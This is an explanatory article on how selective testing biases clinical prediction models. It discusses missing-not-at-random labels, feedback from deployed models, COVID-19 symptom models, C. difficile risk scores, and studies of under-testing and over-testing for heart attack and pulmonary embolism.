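The changed testing policy produces exactly the same rates as the doubled prevalence, and counting tests would not show which had happened. A hospital with twice as much disease that tested every kind of patient half as often would have the same records as the hospital whose doctors tested fewer healthy people.

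A real difference in disease can also produce the same records as a testing policy. Suppose that at hospital E, patients without F truly have a 40% risk, and the staff randomly choose 90% of patients with F and 15% of those without it for testing. They get 90 positive results among 900 patients with F and 60 among 150 without it, the same as hospital A. The model is right about all of E's patients and badly wrong about A's, but no analysis of the records can tell the two hospitals apart.

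*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why P(Y | X) may appear to differ between sites. The disease process may have changed, an unrecorded common cause may have become more or less frequent, or there may be selection bias. All three produce the same statistical pattern but need different solutions. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several changes usually happen at once.

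Other researchers treat changes in recording as a separate kind of shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes "annotation shift", a change in how people assign labels, from changes in prevalence, in how a disease appears in the body, and in the scanner. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, define a shift in which the patients and their disease stay the same while staff change what they record and when. In the available data, this looks like a change in both X and P(Y | X). It can happen within one hospital. In intensive care records from Boston, patients who went on to do well had fewer kinds of test if they arrived at a weekend than similar patients who arrived on a weekday.

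*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a fall in performance into a part due to changes in the distribution of X and a part due to changes in P(Y | X), by changing each while holding the other fixed. However, a new testing policy and a real difference in disease can both contribute to the P(Y | X) part.

Two studies of real hospitals also could not fully explain why models lost accuracy at other sites. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models generally did worse at other sites, and correcting for covariate shift helped little. This suggests that something other than the recorded mix of patients was responsible, but it doesn't show what that was. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* found large differences between two hospitals in both patients and measurements, but could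 not determine how much of the lost accuracy came from each.

### How missing labels distort the performance figures

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients with two features and a model that gave every patient exactly the right risk. The model's true AUROC was 0.84. They then hid some of the labels in five ways and evaluated the same model on the patients whose labels remained.

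| Patients with a label | AUROC (true value 0.84) | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly those whose outcome is hard to predict | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly those whose outcome is easy to predict | 0.91 | Correct |
| All of the healthy and half of the ill | 0.84 | Risks look too high |
| All of the ill and half of the healthy | 0.84 | Risks look too low |

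In the hard and easy cases, the chance of having a label depended only on the features, so the labels were missing at random. Calibration stayed correct because the rate of disease at each level of predicted risk did. The AUROC changed because a group with very high and very low risks is easier to rank than one in which everyone's risk is near 50%.

In the last two cases the labels were MNAR, and calibration was wrong. The share of positive predictions that were correct appeared to be 61% or 86%, when it was actually 75%. The AUROC remained accurate because the labels were missing at random among the ill or among the healthy, so the scores of the people who still had labels were typical of their group.

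MNAR can bias the AUROC as well as calibration. At hospital A, the chance of a test depends on both F and the disease, and the AUROC is 0.65 when it should be 0.50. Corbin and colleagues conclude that MNAR can bias calibration but leaves the AUROC intact, which holds for their simulations. Those simulations also used a model that was correct from the start. Corbin and colleagues note that a model trained on the labelled patients could look well calibrated while giving the wrong risks for everyone else, as happens at A.

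They recovered the true figures in all five cases by weighting each labelled patient by one divided by that patient's chance of having a label. They knew these chances because they had set them, but real hospitals have to estimate them and cannot check the result against untested patients. For the same reason, Ulichney and Coston could report their method's true error in partly simulated data but not in real intensive care records.

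### A model in use changes who gets tested

Once doctors act on a model, it becomes part of the testing policy. Corbin and colleagues built three models from records at Stanford's hospitals and clinics to predict whether a haematocrit, troponin or sodium test would be abnormal. They trained each model on 40,000 tests from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 10,000 from 2020. They then simulated an alert that advised doctors to skip a test when the model was nearly sure of the result.

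If doctors follow the model's advice, the results it predicts best never reach the records. The results that remain are harder to predict, which reduced the apparent AUROC by up to 20% even though the models had not changed. A hospital that monitored only the available results might withdraw a tool that was working as intended.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a small random share of the alerts, such as 5%, and giving the results of those tests 20 times the weight. The hospital then knows each patient's chance of having a label and does not need to guess why doctors ignored some alerts. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUROC, though the estimate was noisier when fewer alerts were withheld. The simulations included only tests that doctors had already ordered, so the method would provide no information about patients whom doctors never thought of testing.

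A model can also appear to improve when using it leads a hospital to find fewer ill patients. Suppose hospital A adopts the model that counts untested patients as negative, which predicts 9% with F and 6% without F. The hospital then tests everyone whose predicted risk is above 8% and nobody else. It runs 1,000 tests instead of 1,050, but finds only 100 of the 200 ill patients, down from 150. In the new records, 10% of patients with F have the disease and none of those without F do. The model's AUROC on these labels rises from 0.55 to 0.76, and a retrained model would give F even more weight.

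Treatment decisions can have the same effect. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. More of them then die early, as predicted, and the model separates them from patients with slower-growing tumours at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes.

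Conversely, if doctors respond to a warning and prevent the predicted event, the model will seem to overestimate risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with low blood pressure in sepsis. A rise or fall in measured performance after a model is introduced is therefore weak evidence about the model unless the hospital also knows how testing and treatment changed.

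### The same problem with a missing predictor

Selective testing also causes problems when the test provides a feature. In *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, Marc Delord examines lactate, a blood marker that intensive care doctors measure when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation. Of 11,362 intensive care stays, 5,752 had a lactate result from the first 24 hours. Delord used these stays to train a model to predict death in hospital without lactate, from features that nearly every patient had, such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness. For patients without a lactate result, the model predicted an average risk of 12.3%, but only 10.3% died.

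The cause is the same as for a missing diagnosis. In Delord's simulations, the model made no such error when the decision to measure depended only on the model's features. When the decision depended on other signs of illness, the model overestimated the risk of a yes-or-no outcome by about five percentage points. The real data fit the second pattern, since patients on a ventilator or with arterial blood samples were more likely to have a lactate result even after Delord accounted for the model's features.

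A common remedy is to fill in the missing values. Delord added lactate to the model. For patients without a lactate result, Delord estimated it from their other features, using the relationship seen in patients who had one. This gave every patient a prediction, but the predicted risk was still too high, by 2.00 percentage points compared with 1.95 for the model without lactate. Delord proves that the two errors are equal under certain assumptions about how the missing values are filled in.

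Researchers could easily miss this error if they validate the model only in patients with complete features. Delord says this often happens with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, a model for people with chronic kidney disease. One version needs a urine albumin measurement, which doctors often order only when they see a reason to. Such a model may perform well in other groups selected in the same way and still be wrong for the wider population it was meant for, much as testing at hospital D would confirm the results from hospital A.

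## What went wrong in models of COVID-19 and other infections?

Tests were scarce in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, so governments and doctors had to choose who got one. The standard test, PCR, detects the virus's genetic material in a nose or throat swab. According to Griffith and colleagues, the UK offered it mainly to people with symptoms serious enough for hospital until the end of April 2020, and many countries tested frontline health workers far more than other people. *Identifiability and estimation under the test-negative design with population controls* (Schnitzer, Harel and colleagues, 2021) describes Canadian testing rules that varied by place and stage of the epidemic. People might need symptoms or another reason to suspect infection, such as health-care work or recent travel.

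Testing rules kept changing, so a few months of results could combine several policies. If a rule is based on symptoms, infection status is missing at random only if the data record those symptoms for everyone, including people who were never tested. The UK Biobank, for example, did not have these symptom data.

### Three ways into a dataset

Griffith and colleagues compare three ways people entered COVID-19 studies: volunteering (for example, through a phone app), getting tested, and being admitted to hospital. Each can make a harmless or harmful factor look protective.

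If only health workers and people ill enough for hospital can get a test, the infected health workers in the data will include many mild cases, while everyone else will be severely ill. Health-care work will then seem to protect against severe COVID-19, even if heavier exposure to the virus makes health workers sicker. Smoking can look protective among hospital patients because smokers go into hospital with many other illnesses, so a smaller share of them than of non-smokers may be there because of COVID-19. Schnitzer and colleagues add that if drivers can reach a test site more easily, owning a car may appear to prevent infection among tested people even if it has no effect.

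These examples are hypothetical, but Griffith and colleagues also examined who had been tested for COVID-19 in the UK Biobank. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had a test on record. The researchers found that 811 of 2,556 characteristics (32%) were associated with having had a test, after allowing for the number of comparisons. These included frailty, medication, air pollution, blood pressure and diet, and one of the strongest associations was with a genetic marker of ancestry. Any of these characteristics could seem related to infection purely because of who was tested. However, the analysis shows only that testing depended on many characteristics, which is compatible with MAR. It shows that the conditions for bias were present, but it could not measure the bias because nobody knew which untested participants had the virus.

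Research on ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, suggests that how people are selected for analysis can reverse an association. Griffith and colleagues describe a study of app users in which people on these drugs were twice as likely to report symptoms suggesting COVID-19, after adjustment for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller extract of the same data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that each analysis selected people differently. However, the analyses also defined infection differently, so the reversal does not prove that selection was the cause.

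### Symptoms recorded after a positive result

*Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms* (Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron, 2021) used data that Israel's health ministry released on everyone who had a PCR test. The ministry's testing criteria included symptoms and their severity, possible exposure to a confirmed case, certain geographical areas, and the risk of complications. The model had eight binary features: sex, age of 60 or over, known contact with a confirmed case, cough, fever, sore throat, shortness of breath and headache.

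The researchers trained the model on 51,831 people tested between 22 and 31 March 2020, of whom 4,769 were positive. They evaluated it on the 47,401 people tested in the following week, of whom 3,624 were positive. The AUROC was 0.90. At one threshold, the model correctly identified 87.3% of the positive cases and 72.0% of the negative ones.

Of the people with a recorded headache, 96.2% had tested positive. The share was 92.4% for shortness of breath and 92.3% for sore throat, compared with 45.9% for fever and 27.4% for cough. Zoabi and colleagues explain that symptom reports were more complete for people who tested positive, because health officials followed them up. The records list a headache for 1,731 of the 8,393 people with a positive result, but for only 68 of the 90,839 with a negative one. A headache rate below one in a thousand among people who tested negative is hard to believe,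 especially when symptoms were a reason for testing.

This bias has been demonstrated, but it is in the features rather than the missing outcomes. As in the hypothetical family history example, the pattern would not hold for someone who has not yet been tested.

Zoabi and colleagues therefore retrained and retested the model without the three badly affected symptoms, and the AUROC fell to 0.862. The drop is only a rough measure of the problem, since headaches and breathlessness may also have some real predictive value. The remaining features may also be biased. Of the people who tested positive, 48.2% had a known contact on record, compared with 1.6% of those who tested negative. Contact does raise the risk of infection, but officials following up a positive case also have more reason to ask about it.

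The second figure also covers only people who got a test. Removing three symptoms changes the model's inputs but does not add anyone who went untested. Zoabi and colleagues say there was no apparent referral bias because nearly everyone in the data met the official criteria for testing. But those criteria separate these people from the general population, for which the researchers recommend the model.

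The eight features do not explain most of the testing. The five symptoms and known contact account for at most 16,792 of the 90,839 negative tests (18%), and that assumes nobody had more than one of them. The other people must have been tested for a reason the features leave out, or had symptoms that nobody recorded. This makes MAR doubtful, but without results from untested Israelis, nobody can tell how wrong the model would be about them.

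The researchers also deleted 10% and then 20% of the entries that recorded a symptom as absent, and the model still did well. But they chose these entries at random, whereas the real gaps depended on the test result.

### From tested app users to untested ones

Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020) applied a model to people who had not been tested. They analysed reports from about 2.6 million users of a symptom-tracking app in the UK and the US between 24 March and 21 April 2020. Only 18,401 of these users had a PCR result. Of those who tested positive, 65% had lost their sense of smell and taste, compared with 22% of those who tested negative.

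The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the 15,638 tested users in the UK. It gives the logarithm of the odds of infection as:

−1.32 − 0.01 × age + 0.44 if male + 1.75 for loss of smell and taste + 0.31 for a persistent cough + 0.49 for severe fatigue + 0.39 for skipped meals

For a 40-year-old woman with none of the four symptoms, this comes to −1.72, a risk of about 15%. Loss of smell and taste alone would raise her risk to 51%. These risks make sense for the tested users in the UK, since 41% of them were positive, but they are much less informative about a woman whom nobody saw a reason to test.

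The AUROC was 0.76, both in the remaining UK users and in tested users in the US. Menni and colleagues then applied the model to 805,753 users who had reported symptoms but had not been tested, and estimated that 140,312 of them (17.42%) were likely to have the virus. They warned that this estimate could be too high, because people were more likely to be tested if they had severe symptoms, had known contact with an infected person, worked in health care or had travelled to high-risk areas.

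In the UK test data, the model classified 22% of people who did not have the virus as infected. At that rate, it would flag 22% of untested users even if none were infected, which is more than the 17.42% it estimated. The false alarm rate among untested users was probably lower, because they had fewer of the symptoms. In the UK, for example, 9.5% of them reported loss of smell and taste, compared with 22.7% of users who tested negative. But the estimate depends on that rate, which nobody had measured.

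Other scientists raised the same problem when the study came out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at possibility of using real-time tracking*, the statistician Kevin McConway said the model could predict results only for people tested under those circumstances, and that no one could tell how well it would work more generally. He also objected to a press release that claimed "nearly 80% accuracy", a figure that does not appear in the study. Of the US users the model predicted to be positive, only 58% were. A review in Johns Hopkins' *Real-time tracking of self-reported symptoms to predict potential COVID-19* also urged caution about who was in the sample.

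A letter in the journal *Family Practice* tested the model on another group, mostly patients whom general practitioners had referred for a test because of symptoms. *Tracking symptoms with app an inexact predictor of coronavirus infection* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that 41% of the positive predictions and 17% of the negative ones were wrong. The letter concluded that the model did not perform well in primary care. But the error rates were similar in Menni and colleagues' own US data, at 42% and 13%. The letter therefore confirms that the model was only moderately accurate among tested people, and gives no information about untested people.

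Researchers nevertheless used the model where test results were scarce. *The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children* describes a questionnaire from April and May 2020 in which eight of more than 6,600 respondents reported a positive test. The researchers applied the model's weights to identify probable cases among the rest. *Using symptom-based case predictions to identify host genetic factors* used the model's predictions as the outcome in a search for genes that affect susceptibility to COVID-19. Any error the model made about untested people would carry over into its results.

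### Fever as a reason for testing

The Israeli data and the app data differ greatly on fever. The odds ratios below are calculated from the published figures and are not adjusted for age or sex.

| People with a test | Fever among positives | Fever among negatives | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, health ministry records | 44.5% | 4.8% | 16 |
| UK app users | 34.3% | 23.9% | 1.7 |
| US app users | 27.7% | 26.3% | 1.1 |

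Fever was one of the most important features in the Israeli model but is not in Menni and colleagues' final model. The virus is unlikely to have differed this much between countries within a few weeks.

Selective testing could explain the low odds ratios in the app data. If fever helps people get a test, many of those who test negative will have a fever from some other illness, and fever will seem only weakly associated with COVID-19. In the UK, 23.9% of users who tested negative had a fever, compared with 9.3% of untested users who answered the questions about symptoms. In Israel, fever was also among the main symptoms in the testing guidelines, which would lower its odds ratio, but incomplete records for people who tested negative would raise it. How much each fault contributes is unclear, because the app users were volunteers who reported their own symptoms.

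Loss of smell looks more dependable. Its adjusted odds ratio was 6.4 in the UK and 10.0 in the US. *App-based symptom tracking to optimize SARS-CoV-2 testing strategy using machine learning* cites a study of 1,543 tested patients around Lyon that also found loss of taste and smell to be the strongest signs. But the UK odds ratio rose from 5.0 to 10.4 in under a month. Menni and colleagues suspect that news coverage of the symptom influenced what users reported. A change in who could get a test might also have contributed.

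### One emergency department in Texas

Chou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Features of Emergency Department Patients from Early COVID-19 Pandemic that Predict*, built a model for an emergency department in Fort Worth. The doctor or physician assistant treating each patient decided whether to order a PCR test. Between 23 February and 12 May 2020, 580 patients had one, and 98 tested positive. The department normally sees about 50,000 patients a year, or about 11,000 over that many days. Even if visits fell by half during the pandemic, only about one patient in ten was tested.

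The researchers trained three kinds of model on the first 348 tested patients and evaluated them on the next 232. The best model had an AUROC of 0.86. At the threshold they used, it correctly classified 98% of patients without the virus as negative but detected only 29% of those with it. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use such a model at triage to send likely cases to an isolation area. The model would then have to assess everyone who arrived, including the large majority whom doctors would not have tested.

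Chou and colleagues name this as a limitation and give an example. Weight and body mass index were among the model's most important features. Heavier people may become sicker with COVID-19, which would make doctors more likely to test them when they are infected. The model could then overestimate how much weight raises the risk of having the virus. Validating the model on later patients could not reveal such an error, because the hospital's testing policy had hardly changed. Selection could therefore have biased the model, but the study has no data on untested patients to show whether it did.

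### Comparing selected patients with a whole population

To measure the effect of selection, researchers need to know what happened to people outside the selected group. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025) had such data for deaths from COVID-19 in Denmark, where PCR tests were free for all residents. Their study, *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure*, followed 3.7 million adults through national registers from March 2020 to April 2021. In the whole population, a small increase in long-term exposure to fine particles (0.55 micrograms per cubic metre) was associated with a 23% higher rate of death from COVID-19. The rate was 8% higher among people who had tested positive and 4% higher among hospital patients.

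Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to collider bias, but part of it may have another cause. If air pollution also makes people more likely to catch the virus, some of its effect on deaths comes from extra infections. That part would disappear in any study of people already infected, even without bias. When the researchers gave more weight to kinds of people underrepresented among the infected, the 8% rose to 19%, close to the population figure. The same method overshot for nitrogen dioxide, another pollutant, giving a hazard ratio 19% higher than the one for the whole population.

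*Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* (Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues, 2024) studied patients admitted with COVID-19 to a hospital trust in south London. Black patients appeared less likely to die than white patients, although earlier research had found a higher risk of death in ethnic minorities. After the researchers weighted the patients using national data on who went into hospital, the result became compatible with the earlier research. They assumed that 90% of people who died of COVID-19 had been in hospital. Official figures for London suggested 72% to 82%, but the result changed little when the researchers varied such assumptions. This is good evidence that selection made Black patients appear less likely to die, though the researchers had no direct data on infected people in the area who stayed at home.

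Both studies concern deaths from COVID-19, not its diagnosis. Measuring the same effect in a diagnostic model would require test results from people who would not otherwise have been tested.

### Separate *C. difficile* models for two hospitals

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and spreads easily in hospitals. Researchers built one model to predict these infections at the University of Michigan's hospitals and another at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Each model used local electronic records to give every adult inpatient a new risk score each day. A single model for both sites would have been difficult to build because they recorded different data. Michigan's data had 4,836 variables, while Boston's had 1,837 and no electronic record of vital signs.

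At both hospitals, clinicians decided whether to send a stool sample for testing. The developers labelled an admission positive if the patient was diagnosed with *C. difficile* during the stay and negative if not, so untested patients counted as uninfected. Michigan had 2,141 cases in 191,014 admissions, and Boston had 552 in 65,718. The developers evaluated each model on its own hospital's most recent year of data and found an AUROC of 0.82 for Michigan and 0.75 for Boston.

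Most of the strongest predictors differed between the hospitals, but a *C. difficile* infection in the past year was a leading risk factor at both. Some of this association is surely real, since the infection often returns. But doctors may also be quicker to test a patient who has had it before, and the labels don't distinguish the two effects.

Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues later trained new versions and tested them on patients admitted during the pandemic (*Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*, 2022).

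| Hospital | AUROC on earlier patients | AUROC on later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 0.744 | 0.748 |
| Michigan | 0.778 | 0.767 |

Kamineni and colleagues conclude that the models were robust to changes in the data. Each model could still predict which patients its hospital would diagnose, despite surges in admissions and staff shortages. This is an advantage of building a model for one hospital, since the model does not have to work under another hospital's testing policy. But the later labels, like the earlier ones, came from clinicians' decisions to test, so the comparison could not reveal infections that the hospital kept missing.

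Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of patients on a hospital's cancer ward have *C. difficile*, and staff test 90% of those cases. On the surgical ward, 1.5% have it, but staff test 60% of those cases. On both wards, 0.9% of patients will have a positive label. A model trained on these labels will give the two wards the same average risk, and it will look perfectly calibrated on both for as long as staff keep the same testing habits. Neither the original work nor the later evaluation reports how many untested patients were infected, so there is no evidence on whether this happened at Michigan or in Boston. If it did, a hospital that used the scores to decide where to step up cleaning or isolate patients would do too little on the wards where staff miss the most cases.

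## What do emergency tests for heart attack and stroke show?

Nobody knows how many untested patients in Michigan or Boston had *C. difficile*. Missed heart attacks and strokes are easier to find, because untreated patients often get worse within days and return to hospital or die, which leaves a record. Several economists have used these records to study whether doctors test the right people. Their work also gives some idea of how far to trust a model trained on test results.

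Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned that health data measure both features and outcomes imperfectly, so an algorithm can reproduce and even magnify doctors' mistakes. "Moral hazard" is health economists' term for the excess testing encouraged when insurers pay for tests rather than results. In Discover Magazine's *How Bias Can Creep Into Health Care Algorithms and Data*, Obermeyer said, "We almost never observe the thing that we really care about." The article explains that an undiagnosed heart attack, for example, never enters the patient's record.

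### A model of who has a blocked artery

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for undiagnosed heart attacks among 129,859 patients who made 246,265 emergency visits to a large urban teaching hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. They excluded patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis, such as from metastatic cancer or dementia.

In this study, a heart attack means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. No test in the emergency department, including troponin, can confirm a blockage. Confirming one requires cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder than usual. In the study, T is 1 if the patient had either procedure within ten days of the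 visit, which happened after 2.9% of visits.

The label is positive if a tested patient also received a stent (a metal tube that reopens the artery) or open-heart surgery within the ten days, as 14.6% did. It therefore depends on decisions to treat as well as to test. If cardiologists treat some people who have no real blockage, the label will overstate how often testing finds one, and so understate how much testing is unnecessary.

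Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict the label from 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit, including the main complaint and two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. The analysis was largely tested-only, with 5,188 tested visits in the training data, but the model's inputs included a prediction of later heart problems learned from untested patients. The researchers held out a quarter of the patients and divided the tested patients in that group into fifths by predicted risk.

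| Predicted risk | Positive label among the tested | Cost of testing per year of life gained | Share of all patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which looks like reasonable value, but the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests as poor value under a common limit of $150,000 per year of life. Selective testing does not undermine this result, because the result covers only people who were tested, and their test results are known. The result does depend on how much stents help. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%, and their conclusion held over a wide range of other values.

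### Why high predicted risk may be wrong

The last column of the table also seems to show the opposite mistake. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, although 42.9% of those tests led to treatment. The untested patients may have had blockages at a different rate, so the test results alone are compatible with a true rate for the whole group anywhere between 16%, if none of the untested had a blockage, and 78%, if all of them did.

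The model's predictions also add up to an implausible total. The held-out data included 266 positive tests. If the predictions were correct, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 more, about ten times as many as the doctors found.

The doctors had information that the model lacked, including the patient's appearance, X-rays and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Research datasets usually omit the tracings, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer had them for some patients. Among patients with the same predicted risk, some features of the tracing predicted both whether doctors ordered a test and whether the test was positive. In Balachandar and colleagues' model, an unrecorded variable affects both T and Y, and the ECG is a real example of such a variable. This is unusually direct evidence that a diagnosis is missing not at random.

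The researchers then used a neural network to add the ECG tracings to the model. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all the untested patients the original model had rated at highest risk. Doctors had evidently seen reassuring tracings and decided not to test. The new predictions may still be too high, because the model could learn only from the results of patients who were tested, and doctors see more than the ECG.

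### What happened to the untested patients

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have tested too little. They then used what happened to those patients to judge whether the doctors were wrong. A poor model could lead them to miss a group with many undiagnosed blockages, but its errors could not change how many patients in a group had heart attacks.

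The researchers counted three kinds of event in the 30 days after the visit: a late diagnosis of a blockage or heart damage, confirmed by a troponin test; a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm; and death. If doctors had skipped testing because they correctly judged patients to be safe, few of these events should have followed. Their benchmark was 2%, the 30-day risk above which widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test.

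Among all eligible untested patients, the rate was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. But the rate rose steeply with predicted risk. The researchers divided patients into ten groups by predicted risk, using cut-offs that split the tested patients equally. The rate was 15.6% in the top group and 6.8% in the next, but these two groups together made up only 0.9% of untested patients. The top four groups, which made up 6.9% of untested patients, all had rates high enough to justify considering a test.

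These events are an imperfect proxy for missed blockages. They can include deaths from other causes within a month, and they leave out nonfatal heart attacks treated in other hospital systems. The 15.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many untested patients had a blockage, and subtracting it from the model's prediction does not give the model's error.

Another objection is that doctors may have recognised that these patients were in danger but considered them too frail for a stent or surgery, and so seen no point in testing them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded untested patients with a positive troponin test or a diagnosis of heart damage at the visit, because they assumed that these patients' doctors had considered a blockage and decided not to pursue it. The remaining high-risk untested patients were 58.5 years old on average, close to the average of 57.8 for tested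 patients and ten years younger than those excluded as unsuitable.

As a further check, the researchers looked for patients whose doctors seemed not to have suspected a heart problem. An ECG is cheap and harmless, and it guides treatment even when the patient is too frail for an operation, so a doctor with any suspicion would order one. In the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 19.1% of all patients had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG. Of these, 4.3% had an event within 30 days, compared with 6.6% of patients who had neither a test for blockage nor a troponin test.

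Both figures are well above 2%, and a reassuring tracing cannot explain why the first group went untested. But 4.3% is clearly below the 7.5% for all untested patients in that quarter, so the doctors could partly tell which of these patients were ill, though they still overlooked many.

### Shifts that test more

The later events show that some untested patients were at high risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helps, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences in how readily staff test. Triage nurses may notice that a patient is sweating, or attribute it to hot weather, and they may or may not tell the doctor. Which nurses a patient meets depends on when the patient happens to arrive.

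For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among everyone else on the same shift. They then compared patients who arrived on different shifts, adjusting for the hour, day of the week, time of year and predicted risk. The analysis used 123,289 first visits. Patients' average predicted risk differed slightly between shifts, but their age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ significantly.

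On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were no healthier a year later than those who arrived on low-testing shifts. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, mortality over the year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. This is the study's best evidence that doctors were missing treatable heart attacks.

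The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. In the highest-risk fifth of patients, 5.8% were tested in the lowest-testing quarter of shifts and 32.3% in the highest-testing quarter. If testing accounts for the whole difference in deaths, roughly one life was saved for every ten extra tests. That is a large benefit for a test that leads to treatment less than half the time, when treatment is supposed to reduce the harm by a quarter. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so the true effect could be much smaller.

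The design also assumes that the shift affects long-term health only through testing for blockages. But a team that notices sweating in more patients may also notice other problems. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would have helped everyone, but only patients at high risk of a blockage benefited. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because those patients were also the most likely to die and so had the most to gain from any improvement in care. The comparison also gives no information about patients whom no shift would test.

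The variation between shifts also matters for prediction models, because records from a single department mix the testing habits of many teams. Low-testing teams cut back on high-risk patients almost as sharply as on low-risk ones. Compared with the highest-testing shifts, they tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients and 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients. A hospital that tells its staff to order fewer tests may therefore lose much of its information about ill patients as well as healthy ones.

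### How much testing was missing

Estimates of under-testing depend heavily on assumptions about untested patients. The cautious estimate counts only the highest-risk fifth of patients, for whom the natural experiment linked more testing to fewer deaths. Testing these patients at the rate of the highest-testing quarter of shifts would increase the total number of tests by 15.6%. The larger estimate, an increase of 99.5%, assumes that testing is as valuable for untested patients as for tested patients with the same predicted risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call that assumption naive, and their ECG results give good reason to distrust it. Their 2021 draft gave a single preferred figure of 61%, but the later range better reflects what the data can support.

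To see whether the hospital was unusual, the researchers repeated the analysis of tests and later events on a national sample from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The sample covered 4,425,247 emergency visits between 2009 and 2013, and doctors tested 4.4% of the patients. By the same standards, 52.6% of tests were unnecessary, and the number of missing tests was at least 17.9% of the number performed.

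The national evidence on under-testing is weaker. Insurance claims contain no ECG tracings, laboratory values or arrival times, so the researchers could not confirm heart damage, check whether doctors had suspected it, or compare shifts. Also, 5.3% of all untested patients had an event within 30 days, partly because they were older and sicker, so a rate above the 2% benchmark is much weaker evidence of under-testing.

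### Did doctors rely too much on chest pain?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to explain the doctors' mistakes. The simple statistical model that best matched the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also seemed to give too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

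But this analysis treats the predicted risk as correct, and that prediction comes largely from tested patients. Among tested patients, a symptom that helps people get a test can look less important than it is, as may have happened with fever in the COVID-19 app data. The model may therefore underestimate how much chest pain matters, which would make doctors seem to pay too much attention to it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that symptoms added nothing to the model's predictions of test results, but they could check this only among tested patients. They describe these findings as suggestive, which seems right. Their evidence on later events does not have this weakness.

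### CT scans for clots in the lung

An earlier study had also found a mixture of too much and too little testing, though it did not follow untested patients. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examined CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of a lung artery, usually by a blood clot. It causes breathlessness, chest pain or a bloody cough, all of which have many other, more common causes. Doctors ordered a scan in 3.8% of 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009, and 6.9% of those scans were positive.

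The study assumes that each doctor orders a scan when the patient's risk exceeds that doctor's own threshold. Suppose one doctor's threshold is 2% and another's is 10%. Among the patients each doctor was barely willing to scan, about 2% of the first doctor's will test positive and about 10% of the second's. The share of these borderline patients who test positive therefore reveals each doctor's threshold, even if the two doctors see different kinds of patient.

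Abaluck and colleagues used this method to estimate that 84% of doctors scanned too much, meaning that the costs of scanning their borderline patients exceeded the benefits. If no doctor had scanned too much, there would have been half as many scans.

The researchers also compared what predicted getting a scan with what predicted a positive result. Doctors gave too little weight to recognised risk factors in the patient's medical history. They scanned too many people who had previously been diagnosed with another condition that feels like an embolism. Black patients got fewer scans than others despite their higher risk.

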